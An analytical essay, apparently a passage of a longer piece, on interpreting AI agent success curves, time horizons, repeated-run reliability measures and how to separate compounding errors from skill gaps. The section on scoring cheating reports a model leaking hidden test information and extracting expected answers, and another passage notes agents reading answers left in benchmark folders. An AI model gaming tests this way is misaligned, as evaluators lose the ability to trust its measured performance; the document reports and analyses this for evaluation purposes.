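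| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Hazard per hour implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 1 hour | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.46 |
| 3 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.21 |

For very short tasks, the average hazard is halfway between 0.2 and 2. For three-hour tasks, almost all the successes are on easy tasks, so the average success rate falls at nearly the same slow rate as the success rate on easy tasks. The implied hazard is four-fifths lower than for very short tasks, although the agent's risk stayed constant throughout each task.

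This invented agent has a T50 of 54 minutes and a T80 of 13 minutes, close to METR's 59 and 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of 0.81. Ord warned in 2025 that mixing easier and harder tasks could have this effect, but his February 2026 post doesn't mention it.

Zhao shows that mixing constant hazards in the right proportions can produce any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53. Demographers have long known of this effect. A population's death rate can fall while each person's risk stays the same, because the frailest people die first.

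The hazard rate could even rise during every task. In another of Zhao's examples, three sets of tasks produce the same curve, although the hazard falls during each task in one set, stays constant in another and rises steeply in the third. The curves can match because the sets also differ in how widely difficulty varies. Under Zhao's assumptions, averaging across tasks can only flatten the curve, so a fitted k of 0.6 means that k within a task is at least 0.6.

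A steep curve would therefore be more informative than a flat one. If METR's logistic curve is correct, constant hazards cannot produce a β above 1 (a T80 more than a quarter of T50). In METR's older data, Zhao finds a β above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. In the newer data, only one of 20 models has a β above 1.

Those estimates come without margins of error, and they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A β of 1.11 makes T80 0.29 times T50. A Weibull curve with the same ratio has a k of 0.91, which a mixture of constant hazards could produce. Two curves that match both of METR's published horizons can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what happens during a task.

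### Tasks of different lengths are different tasks

In METR's task set, the kind of work also changes with task length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours, but METR had only six tasks in that range, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity. If so, the drop in success at two hours mostly reflects a missing skill, or one the model tended not to use.

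Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models, which is also difficult to reconcile with a hazard rate. If failures followed a hazard rate, this would mean that agents almost never make a fatal mistake between the second and thirtieth minutes of a task, then start making them again. More likely, METR's 30-minute tasks happen to require little that its 2-minute tasks don't.

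*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, separates an agent's effort from its success. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. They had difficulty with 76% of the tasks that should take a person more than two hours, but also with 44% of those that should take less than half an hour, because these short tasks required them to interpret what was on the screen and respond to it. If short tasks include many that an agent cannot do and long tasks include some that it can do easily, the curve will be flat, whatever happens during a run.

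### The same curve from missing skills

Skill gaps can produce a Weibull curve without any hazard rate at all. Suppose an agent never makes a random error but lacks a share g of the skills that tasks may require. If a task requires m different skills, chosen at random, the agent has all of them with probability:

success = (1 − g)^m

Longer tasks require more skills, but probably not in proportion to their length. Someone who spends a second hour on a program will mostly use the same skills as in the first, much as a book twice as long doesn't use twice as many different words. Suppose m grows as a power of length, so that m = c × t^b, where c is the number of skills in a one-hour task and t is in hours. Then:

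success = (1 − g)^(c × t^b)

This is a Weibull curve with k equal to b. If the agent lacks 2% of skills, a one-hour task requires 20 of them, and b is 0.6, its success rates are:

| Task length | Different skills required | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 54% |
| 4 hours | 46 | 40% |
| 8 hours | 70 | 24% |

The agent's T50 is about 2 hours 28 minutes and its T80 is 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. A Weibull curve fitted to its results has a k of 0.6. The agent completes each task either every time or never, and its k is below 1 only because long tasks reuse skills. An analyst who saw the k of 0.6 might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

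A k above 1 would also be consistent with both explanations. The hazard rate might rise because errors lead to more errors. But long tasks might also require disproportionately many skills, as Newman's account of large software projects suggests, which would make b greater than 1. Every value of k therefore fits some version of each explanation.

Under both explanations, the curve should also change in the same way as agents improve. If developers halve the error rate throughout every task, or halve a small share of missing skills, k stays the same and every horizon grows by the same factor. With a k of 0.6, that factor is 3.2. Hamilton found that newer models differ in the level of the hazard rate but not in k, as both explanations predict.

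### The human curve

Ord considers the gap between people's k of 0.37 and the typical agent's 0.6 important. Hamilton takes it as a sign that people correct their errors better. This is plausible, since a person who has understood a task in the first few minutes can often find a way to finish it. But a flat curve is no better evidence of error correction in people than in agents.

The human curve is, if anything, weaker evidence of error correction, because it also pools contractors of different ability. If half of them had a hazard of 0.2 per hour and the other half had a hazard of 2 per hour, their combined curve would have the same shape as the curve for a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if nobody ever corrected an error.

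METR's contractors also often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and people with little incentive to finish may give up. If they abandon one task in five, regardless of length, their success rate can't exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks. This lowers the left end of the curve and makes k smaller, although it has nothing to do with how people handle errors.

The curve is also uncertain for the longest tasks. According to its January 2026 update, METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and has estimated the rest. A long task that no contractor completed has no measured time. If the curve for humans leaves out such tasks or places them at the wrong length, people will look better or worse at long tasks than they are.

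The human curve is a poor description of any one person, especially on very short tasks. With a T50 of an hour and a half and a k of 0.37, people would have a T99 of about a twentieth of a second, meaning they would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that short or shorter.

### T50 and T80 growing at the same pace

METR writes on its tracker that it expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because T50 and T80 have doubled at almost the same pace.

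The 50% and 80% horizons (T50 and T80) grow at similar rates partly because METR gets both from the same two-parameter curve. When Gulyas used logistic curves, T50 and T80 both doubled every 121 days. When he used curves with no fixed shape, T50 doubled every 130 days and T80 every 111. That difference is small and may well be noise, but the shape of the curve could have changed somewhat.

If k has stayed constant, agents cannot have improved only by eliminating slips on easy tasks, since T80 would then have grown faster than T50. Nor can they have improved only on the hardest tasks, since T50 would then have grown faster than T80. But if agents also fail 0.5% of the time for reasons unrelated to length, they will not reach 99.9% success at any task length until developers fix those failures, however quickly T50 and T80 grow.

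Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Their list draws on both explanations. The curve shows the combined effect of these improvements but not how much each contributed.

### What the curve can establish

The curve is evidence against the simplest version of the small-errors explanation, in which every task has the same constant hazard rate per minute of recorded human time. In most published fits, the ratio of T80 to T50 is lower than this version predicts, although errors in the recorded times explain some of the gap. The half-life formula is therefore unsuitable for estimating an agent's success on tasks much longer or shorter than its T50. But small repeated errors could still be the main cause of failure if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others.

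The curve is also useful for prediction, whatever the cause of the failures. For a new task of the same kind as METR's, the different curves predict similar success rates when the agent's expected rate is between 20% and 80%. They don't show what would happen if that task became twice as long. The agent's success rate might hardly change if the extra work only repeated earlier steps, or drop to zero if it required a skill the agent lacks.

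In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent has an even chance of being on a hard one when it starts. If someone checks its work after three hours and finds no fatal error, that chance is less than 1%. The rest of the task is then much safer than it seemed at the start, even though the agent hasn't improved, because the task is almost certainly an easy one. This holds only if the remaining hours are like the first three. Three good hours of writing code are little evidence that the agent can deal with a client who changes the requirements.

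## Repeating the same task many times

Running a failed task again helps to show why the agent failed. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs. Its failure looks systematic, as if it lacked a skill or some information. Qwen scored 0.80 in its best run but scored lower in its other runs. It can evidently do most of the task, so its worse runs look like chance failures.

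METR's success curve mixes these two kinds of failure, but the separate runs behind it can help to tell them apart.

### Success in any run and in every run

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two numbers. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent:

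pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. When an agent attempts each task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. *RideWay* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write short programs. Pass@k suits that work because a programmer can generate eight programs, test them all and keep one that passes. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, where an agent should treat every customer correctly.

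The three agents below all succeed in 50% of their runs.

| Agent | Success rate on each task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip agent | 50% on every task | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90/10 agent | 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| All-or-nothing agent | 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task can complete any of them, but users can't rely on it to succeed on a given attempt. Retrying doesn't help an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, but users can learn which tasks to give it.

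*Bank-World* (2026) ran four models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. It estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if a model passes a task in six of eight runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%.

| Model | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1–7 times | Tasks passed all 8 times | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
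|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 24% | 13% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 33% | 27% | 24% |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 | 44% | 36% | 32% |

Grok and Sol each passed 20 of the 25 tasks at least once, so both have a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol passed eight tasks in all eight attempts, while Grok did so on only one task. If Opus had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^2 of 33% would imply a pass^8 of about 1%. Its actual pass^8 was 24%, so its success depends heavily on the task.

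### Variance within tasks and between tasks

Pass@k and pass^k depend on the number of runs and on the agent's average success rate, so it is hard to compare agents with them. Splitting the variance in outcomes avoids much of this problem.

Each run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If m is the agent's average success rate, the total variance of these scores is m(1 − m), or 0.25 for the three agents that average 50%. Some of this variance lies within tasks, because runs of the same task end differently. It equals the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The rest lies between tasks, because some tasks have higher success rates than others. The between-task share is:

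share = (variance of p) / (m(1 − m))

The coin-flip agent has the same p on every task, so its share is 0. The all-or-nothing agent has a share of 1. For the 90/10 agent, p is always 0.4 above or below the average, so the variance of p is 0.4² = 0.16 and the share is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation coefficient. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that researchers report it alongside accuracy.

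One can estimate the share from published scores if a benchmark reports enough of them. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can program the rules of video games, ran three models three times on each task. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three columns.

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all 3 times | Between-task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
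| Qwen-3.8-Max | 45% | 63% | 28% | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 49% | 22% | 0.61 |
| Kimi-K3 | 35% | 51% | 15% | 0.47 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 have the same average, but chance affects Kimi-K3's results more. For all three models, roughly half the variance comes from chance and half from differences among tasks.

### Why the tasks must be equally long

Compounding errors make longer tasks harder, so a high between-task share is not by itself evidence of skill gaps. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a T50 of two hours. It completes 92% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 0.4% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, the between-task share is 0.84, even though the agent has no skill gaps.

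A fair test therefore compares tasks of the same length, preferably close to the agent's T50. On much shorter or longer tasks, repeated runs will mostly end the same way whichever explanation is right. Near T50, an agent that fails only through compounding errors should complete every task about half the time, like the coin-flip agent, while an agent with skill gaps should complete some tasks nearly always and others nearly never.

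METR has published results from repeated attempts by GPT-5, whose T50 it puts at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in this comparison. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Compounding errors alone would almost never produce this. With a constant hazard rate, GPT-5 would succeed 63% of the time on a 90-minute task and 40% of the time on a three-hour task. In six runs, the number METR now uses, it would succeed every time or fail every time on only 3% to 7% of such tasks. METR found that all runs had the same result on about two-thirds of tasks. Even the 90/10 agent would have unanimous results on only 53%.

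Errors in the task lengths could explain part of the split. Suppose a third of the tasks recorded at exactly T50 really take a third as long, a third take the recorded time, and a third take three times as long. Compounding would then give success rates of 79%, 50% and 13%, and all six runs would have the same result on about a quarter of the tasks, which is still far below two-thirds.

Tasks that take people equally long could also differ in how many chances for error they give an agent. But if an agent had the same error rate on every step, a task it completes 10% of the time would need 22 times as many necessary steps as one it completes 90% of the time. In *Beyond pass@1*, the number of tool calls agents made on tasks of about an hour differed by a factor of about six at most. Some tasks must therefore contain steps that are much riskier for the agent, which means its skills are uneven.

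This result rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, so each third may contain fewer than five. Nguyen and Fithian covered many more tasks and found that runs of the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. But their tasks include very short and very long ones, on which agreement between runs is easy to explain. METR publishes its data on individual runs, so other researchers can repeat the equal-length test for other models.

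The third of tasks with mixed results is harder to interpret, because an agent that makes small errors everywhere and an agent with one weak step would both produce such results. Repeating a whole task can reveal a step that an agent nearly always fails, but not one where it is merely weak.

### The same test on GAIA

Mustahsan and colleagues have better data on individual tasks, because they ran each question 64 times. One of their benchmarks, GAIA, divides its questions into three levels. Level 1 questions take up to five steps, Level 2 five to ten, and Level 3 any number. Comparing questions within a level removes some of the effect of length.

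| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-5's accuracy | Between-task share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 54% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 44% | 0.63 |

GPT-5's accuracy is close to half at every level. If its failures came from errors compounding over equally long tasks, the share would be near 0. The actual shares are similar to METR's, which is 0.67 if GPT-5 has a 50% chance on METR's mixed tasks and is certain to succeed or fail on the others. Chance matters more at Level 3, which is what we would expect if longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to slip, but 26 questions are too few to be sure.

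Part of the split could come from the experiment itself. Mustahsan and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it took longer than 120 seconds. A question that always takes the agent three minutes would look like one it could never answer.

A more capable model's results are not always more predictable. The researchers also tested models on 50 questions from FRAMES, which measures how well they find and combine information from several documents. GPT-5 with web search was right 77% of the time and had a between-task share of 0.50. GPT-4o with web search was right 64% of the time and had a share of 0.74. GPT-5 had higher variance within questions, so some of its gains may be on questions that it now answers correctly only some of the time.

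Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high share as good reliability, because a repeated run will probably give the same result. But those results include failures, so an agent with a share of 1 fails the same tasks every time.

### Tasks that an agent never solves

A few failures in a row do not prove that an agent cannot do a task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and never solved 83 of them. According to the paper, an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all eight 43% of the time.

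One can check by running the unsolved tasks again. In 664 further runs, slightly modified versions of the agent succeeded only 10 times, on seven of the 83 tasks. With a 10% chance of success on every task, they would have succeeded about 66 times. The agent's true average success rate on these tasks was therefore probably below 2%, and most of its failures were systematic.

These later runs are better evidence than the first eight, because the researchers selected the tasks for having no successes in those eight. Some tasks will have been selected through bad luck, and only new runs can show which ones. The same applies to tasks that an agent seems to have mastered. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed in six runs out of six 53% of the time, so some of GPT-5's "always" tasks are probably "usually" tasks.

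It takes 29 successes in a row to rule out a 90% success rate with 95% confidence. Few benchmarks run a task that often, partly because they are designed to measure averages. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives an average with a 68% smaller standard error than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But four runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one task.

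Too few runs also inflate the between-task share if researchers calculate it from observed success rates without a correction. If the coin-flip agent tries each task twice, it will by luck fail some tasks twice and pass others twice. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues used would then give a share of a third instead of 0, and with eight runs it would still give a ninth. In their data, GPT-4o's share at GAIA's Level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64.

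Combining several models' results also creates a false impression, because an average success rate cannot show whether any one model is inconsistent. On the easiest of *RideWay*'s 58 tasks, 24 models succeeded in 87.5% of their runs. Twenty of them succeeded in all three of their runs, two failed in all three, and only two had mixed results. The average would be the same if each model had failed one attempt in eight.

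### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The most extensive study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each of the 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times.

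The researchers borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They define twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The overall reliability score averages only the first three groups, because including safety could let a good average hide a rare disaster.

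The most relevant measure is outcome consistency. If p is the share of an agent's runs of a task that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way, whether in success or failure, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The other consistency measures compare how the agent worked. One measures whether it used the same mix of actions in each run, and another whether it took them in the same order. A third falls as the agent's time, calls and spending vary more between runs. An agent scores 0.61 on this measure if the standard deviation of each is half its average.

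When agents repeated a task, the mix of actions they took was more consistent than the order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning, but a varying order doesn't necessarily make an agent unreliable, because different sequences of actions can lead to the right answer. A programmer, for example, might write the tests before the code one day and after it the next.

Their main claim is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. They found that two years of new models brought moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while agents on GAIA have to work on the open web.

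Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists current scores for the 15 agents. The most reliable agent has an overall reliability of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%, while the most accurate, at 80.0%, ranks third for reliability. The tracker's latest update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

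The comparison with accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built their measures. They wanted a score that would not rise automatically with accuracy, so an agent that consistently fails can score well. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of its runs and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another agent succeeds in 50.3% and scores 0.55. A model that goes from always failing a task to completing it half the time becomes more useful but less consistent. Robustness has little room to improve because the agents' scores already range from 0.84 to 0.99.

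Princeton University has also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. In the preprint, a mistake gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree. The scores of 30% to 75% that the team first reported were therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. The coin-flip agent would have scored about 6%, so even the least consistent of those models was much more consistent than that agent.

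### Nines, gaps or neither

Outcome consistency alone measures neither how reliable an agent is nor whether it has skill gaps. An agent that completes every task 90% of the time has small, evenly spread errors and scores 0.64. An agent that completes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time gets the same score, even though it has something close to skill gaps.

These two agents differ in accuracy, and combining accuracy with outcome consistency gives a rough estimate of the between-task share. Four agents on the tracker have accuracies between 46% and 53%. After a correction for having only five runs, their shares are 0.44, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.66. These estimates mix two benchmarks and don't hold task length constant, but they again suggest that chance and differences between tasks both contribute substantially to the results.

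The experiments are also far too small to confirm success rates of 99.9% or higher. Confirming a rate of 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and each agent in the study had only 955 runs under normal conditions. Even if all 955 had succeeded, they would have established a success rate of only about 99.7%.

In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether agents could become so accurate that the pattern of their failures would no longer matter. They think this would take three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track to get there. Like Karpathy, they expect each further nine to be about as hard as the last.

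The researchers also explain how they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, and reliability could still be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years, though the researchers don't expect progress to be linear.

The researchers' figure of three to five nines applies to whole tasks. An agent would need about 99.999% reliability per step to reach even three nines (99.9%) on a task of 100 necessary steps.

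The predictability scores may be more direct evidence about skill gaps, because an agent that always fails at a certain kind of task could in principle learn to recognise such tasks. The tracker measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. For most agents, confidence is therefore a poor guide to which tasks they will fail, even if their failures are systematic.

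### Faulty tests that look like missing skills

A task with a wrong answer key looks like a skill gap, because every agent fails it every time. Other researchers found errors, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

Suppose an agent completes each of the 26 sound tasks 90% of the time and always fails the 24 faulty ones. Its between-task share is 0.81 on the full set and 0 on the sound tasks. All of the apparent unevenness comes from the test, because the agent is equally good at every sound task. In the actual test, an agent may have been able to pass some of the faulty tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues went from the full set to only the sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models, but consistency did not reliably improve.

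The software around an agent can cause the same confusion. When the Princeton team audited their own system, they found it lacked a component for opening Excel files, so the agent failed every task that included an Excel file. Anyone looking only at the results might have concluded that language models cannot read spreadsheets.

The audit also found problems that could make an agent look better than it was. The folder that held each GAIA question also held its answer, and agents sometimes visited websites that had copied the benchmark. An agent that finds the answer in one of these places on every run seems to have mastered the task.

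Before treating a repeated failure as a skill gap, researchers should check that somebody can complete the task with the same tools and time limit. A different agent's success in the same software shows that the task is possible. If every agent fails, someone has to read the runs to check whether the task can be done at all.

### Sampling settings and wording

How much an agent's runs differ depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. Suppose that at some step a model gives the wrong action a probability of 51% and the right one 49%. With ordinary sampling, it will choose the wrong action in about half of its runs. At zero, it should choose the wrong action every time, so a near-even choice will look like a skill gap.

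Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change which token the model picks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.

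A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be luck. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. They also found that runs of the same task diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. An early difference in wording or action can thus put two runs on separate paths, even if the agent's mistake comes much later.

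Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the reasoning models they tested did not allow this and ran at their default settings. Many of the older models therefore ran with less randomness than many of the newer ones. This could account for some of the slow progress in consistency, although the study does not measure how much.

Repeating a task in exactly the same words can also make a failure look more fundamental than it is, because an agent may misread one phrase every time and have no trouble with another. Rabanser and colleagues generated five rewordings of each task, written as a hurried person might type them, and measured the ratio of the agents' accuracy on these to their accuracy on the original wording. On the tracker, this ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Varying the wording and other incidental details between runs, while keeping the work the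 same, is therefore a better way to identify a skill gap, since a missing skill should cause failures in all the versions.

### How to score cheating

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding how to score them.

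The decision can greatly change a time horizon. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's T50 | 95% confidence interval |
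|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removes the run from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Removing the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks that would have helped to determine the time horizon. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

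Cheating also distorts the test for skill gaps. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task honestly but finds the hidden answer in half of its runs. Counting cheating as success makes the agent seem able to do the task but prone to chance failures. If cheating counts as failure, the agent fails every run, which correctly shows a skill gap, but an agent that could have solved the task honestly and took the shortcut every time would also fail every run. The researchers would have to close the loophole and rerun the task to tell the two agents apart.

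## Varying length and skills separately

Repeated runs show whether an agent keeps failing at a task, but not whether the cause is the task's length or the skills it needs. In most benchmarks, longer tasks also tend to need more kinds of skill. If an agent succeeds less often on an eight-hour job than on a ten-minute one, either the extra steps or the extra skills could explain the difference.

METR's tasks cannot separate the two either. METR deliberately avoids long tasks that are only a series of short ones, which are the kind that could get longer without requiring different skills. Some of its long tasks are also long mainly because they are hard. METR's David Rein described one to AXRP in which an agent has to break a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The agent must know which published attack applies and how to adapt it. Rein thought this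 task depended more on expertise than on taking many actions.

Researchers can learn more by varying task length and the skills required separately. Three imaginary agents illustrate what to expect. Each attempts a 100-step task and must get every step right to succeed. The slipping agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right. The gapped agent always gets steps right except for one kind, which it gets right only 40% of the time, and the task contains one step of that kind. The self-conditioning agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right until its first error, and a 97% chance for as long as one of its errors remains in its context.

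| Experiment | Slipping agent | Gapped agent | Self-conditioning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 routine steps | Success falls from 37% to 13% | Stays at 40% | Falls from 37% to 13%, with errors more frequent after the first |
| Keep 100 steps, but swap a routine one for a new kind that the gapped agent also gets right 40% of the time | Stays at 37% | Falls from 40% to 16% | Stays at 37% |
| Retry the failed step alone | Right 99% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Right 99% of the time alone, 97% with the old history |
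| Correct an error at step 40 and let the run continue | 55% of runs finish without another error | All finish, or 40% if another hard step follows | 55% if the error is erased, 16% if it stays in the context |
| Take the majority of three tries at every step | Rises from 37% to 97% | Falls from 40% to 35% | Rises to 97%, but voting helps less once the context contains errors |

The slipping agent differs from the gapped agent in every row, but it differs clearly from the self-conditioning agent only when the experimenter controls which errors remain in the context.

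### Longer tasks with the same skills

The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues lengthens a task without adding skills, because every turn requires the same lookup and addition. Rein told AXRP that tests like this, which count how many times a model can repeat a basic action before it goes off track, are useful for bounding what models can do. He was more doubtful that such simple tests could explain how models perform on realistic work.

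On more realistic tasks, how researchers count length matters. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly describes an agent that takes 50 actions on a short, simple task because it keeps failing at one part. Researchers who sort runs by the number of actions will find that long runs fail more often, even if task length has no effect on failure. They should therefore count only the steps that the task requires.

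*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* extends tasks by making them deeper. A plain sequence of actions has a depth of one. A task that requires following one plan if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, then merging the results, has a depth of three. This controls length better than an ordinary benchmark does, but deeper tasks also require branching and merging, which a plain sequence doesn't.

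Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, came closer. They built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including logistics, finance and manufacturing, and lengthened the tasks by adding work that reuses the same documented procedures. They measured a task's size by the number of tokens a successful scripted run exchanges with its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 to about a million. If errors compound at a constant rate, a model's success rate on the largest tasks should be its success rate on the smallest raised to the 16th power.

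| Model | Success at 64,000 tokens | Success at 1 million tokens | Prediction from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 0.002% |

All five models succeeded much less often as the tasks grew. An agent whose only weakness was a skill gap would not show this decline if the added work were routine. The models also did better on the largest tasks than compounding errors would predict. Averaging over the seven businesses probably explains much of that difference, because mixing easy and hard tasks flattens any success curve. On the largest tasks, Grok succeeded 83% of the time in logistics and never in research or manufacturing.

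But larger tasks also required more coordination, because each new piece depended on earlier ones or competed with them for resources. Agents also stopped early more often. Among runs with a wrong final answer, the share that met less than a quarter of the goals and left more than half of the allowed tool calls unused rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest. Random slips seem unlikely to have caused this. It looks more like a weakness in persisting through a large job, which a short task would hardly reveal. The software may also have contributed, because it replaced the agent's history with a summary whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens.

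Agents also became less reliable at repairs as tasks grew. When a goal failed a check, agents fixed it within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% of the time on the largest. Either self-conditioning or a crowded context could cause this decline. Liu and colleagues' experiment does not separate their effects, because the earlier errors stayed in the history.

### More skills in a task of the same length

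The reverse experiment keeps the number of necessary steps fixed and varies the kind of work. In one version, an agent might convert 20 files from one format to another. In the other, it might do 20 different small jobs, each of which takes a person as long as one conversion.

Suppose an agent is 99% reliable on nine of ten kinds of step and 60% reliable on the tenth. It completes a 20-step task made up of the nine easy kinds 82% of the time, but a 20-step task with two steps of each kind only 30% of the time. An explanation that assumes one error rate for all steps predicts the same success rate on both tasks.

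The experiment is more informative if the researchers first test each kind of step alone. They can then multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. A close match would mean that the agent's strengths and weaknesses on single steps account for its failures. If the whole-task rate is lower than the product, then combining the steps causes additional failures, for example because the agent has trouble switching between kinds of work or because one error leads to others.

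A test that cleanly separates length from skills is hard to find. *SkillsBench* (2026) sorts 87 tasks by how many skill packages (sets of written instructions for a procedure) come with them. Without the packages, agents passed 32.2% of tasks with one package, 34.4% of tasks with two or three, and 34.8% of tasks with four or more. At face value, needing more skills did not make agents fail more often. But the comparison does not control for task length or difficulty, and the number of packages written for a task is a poor measure of how many abilities it requires.

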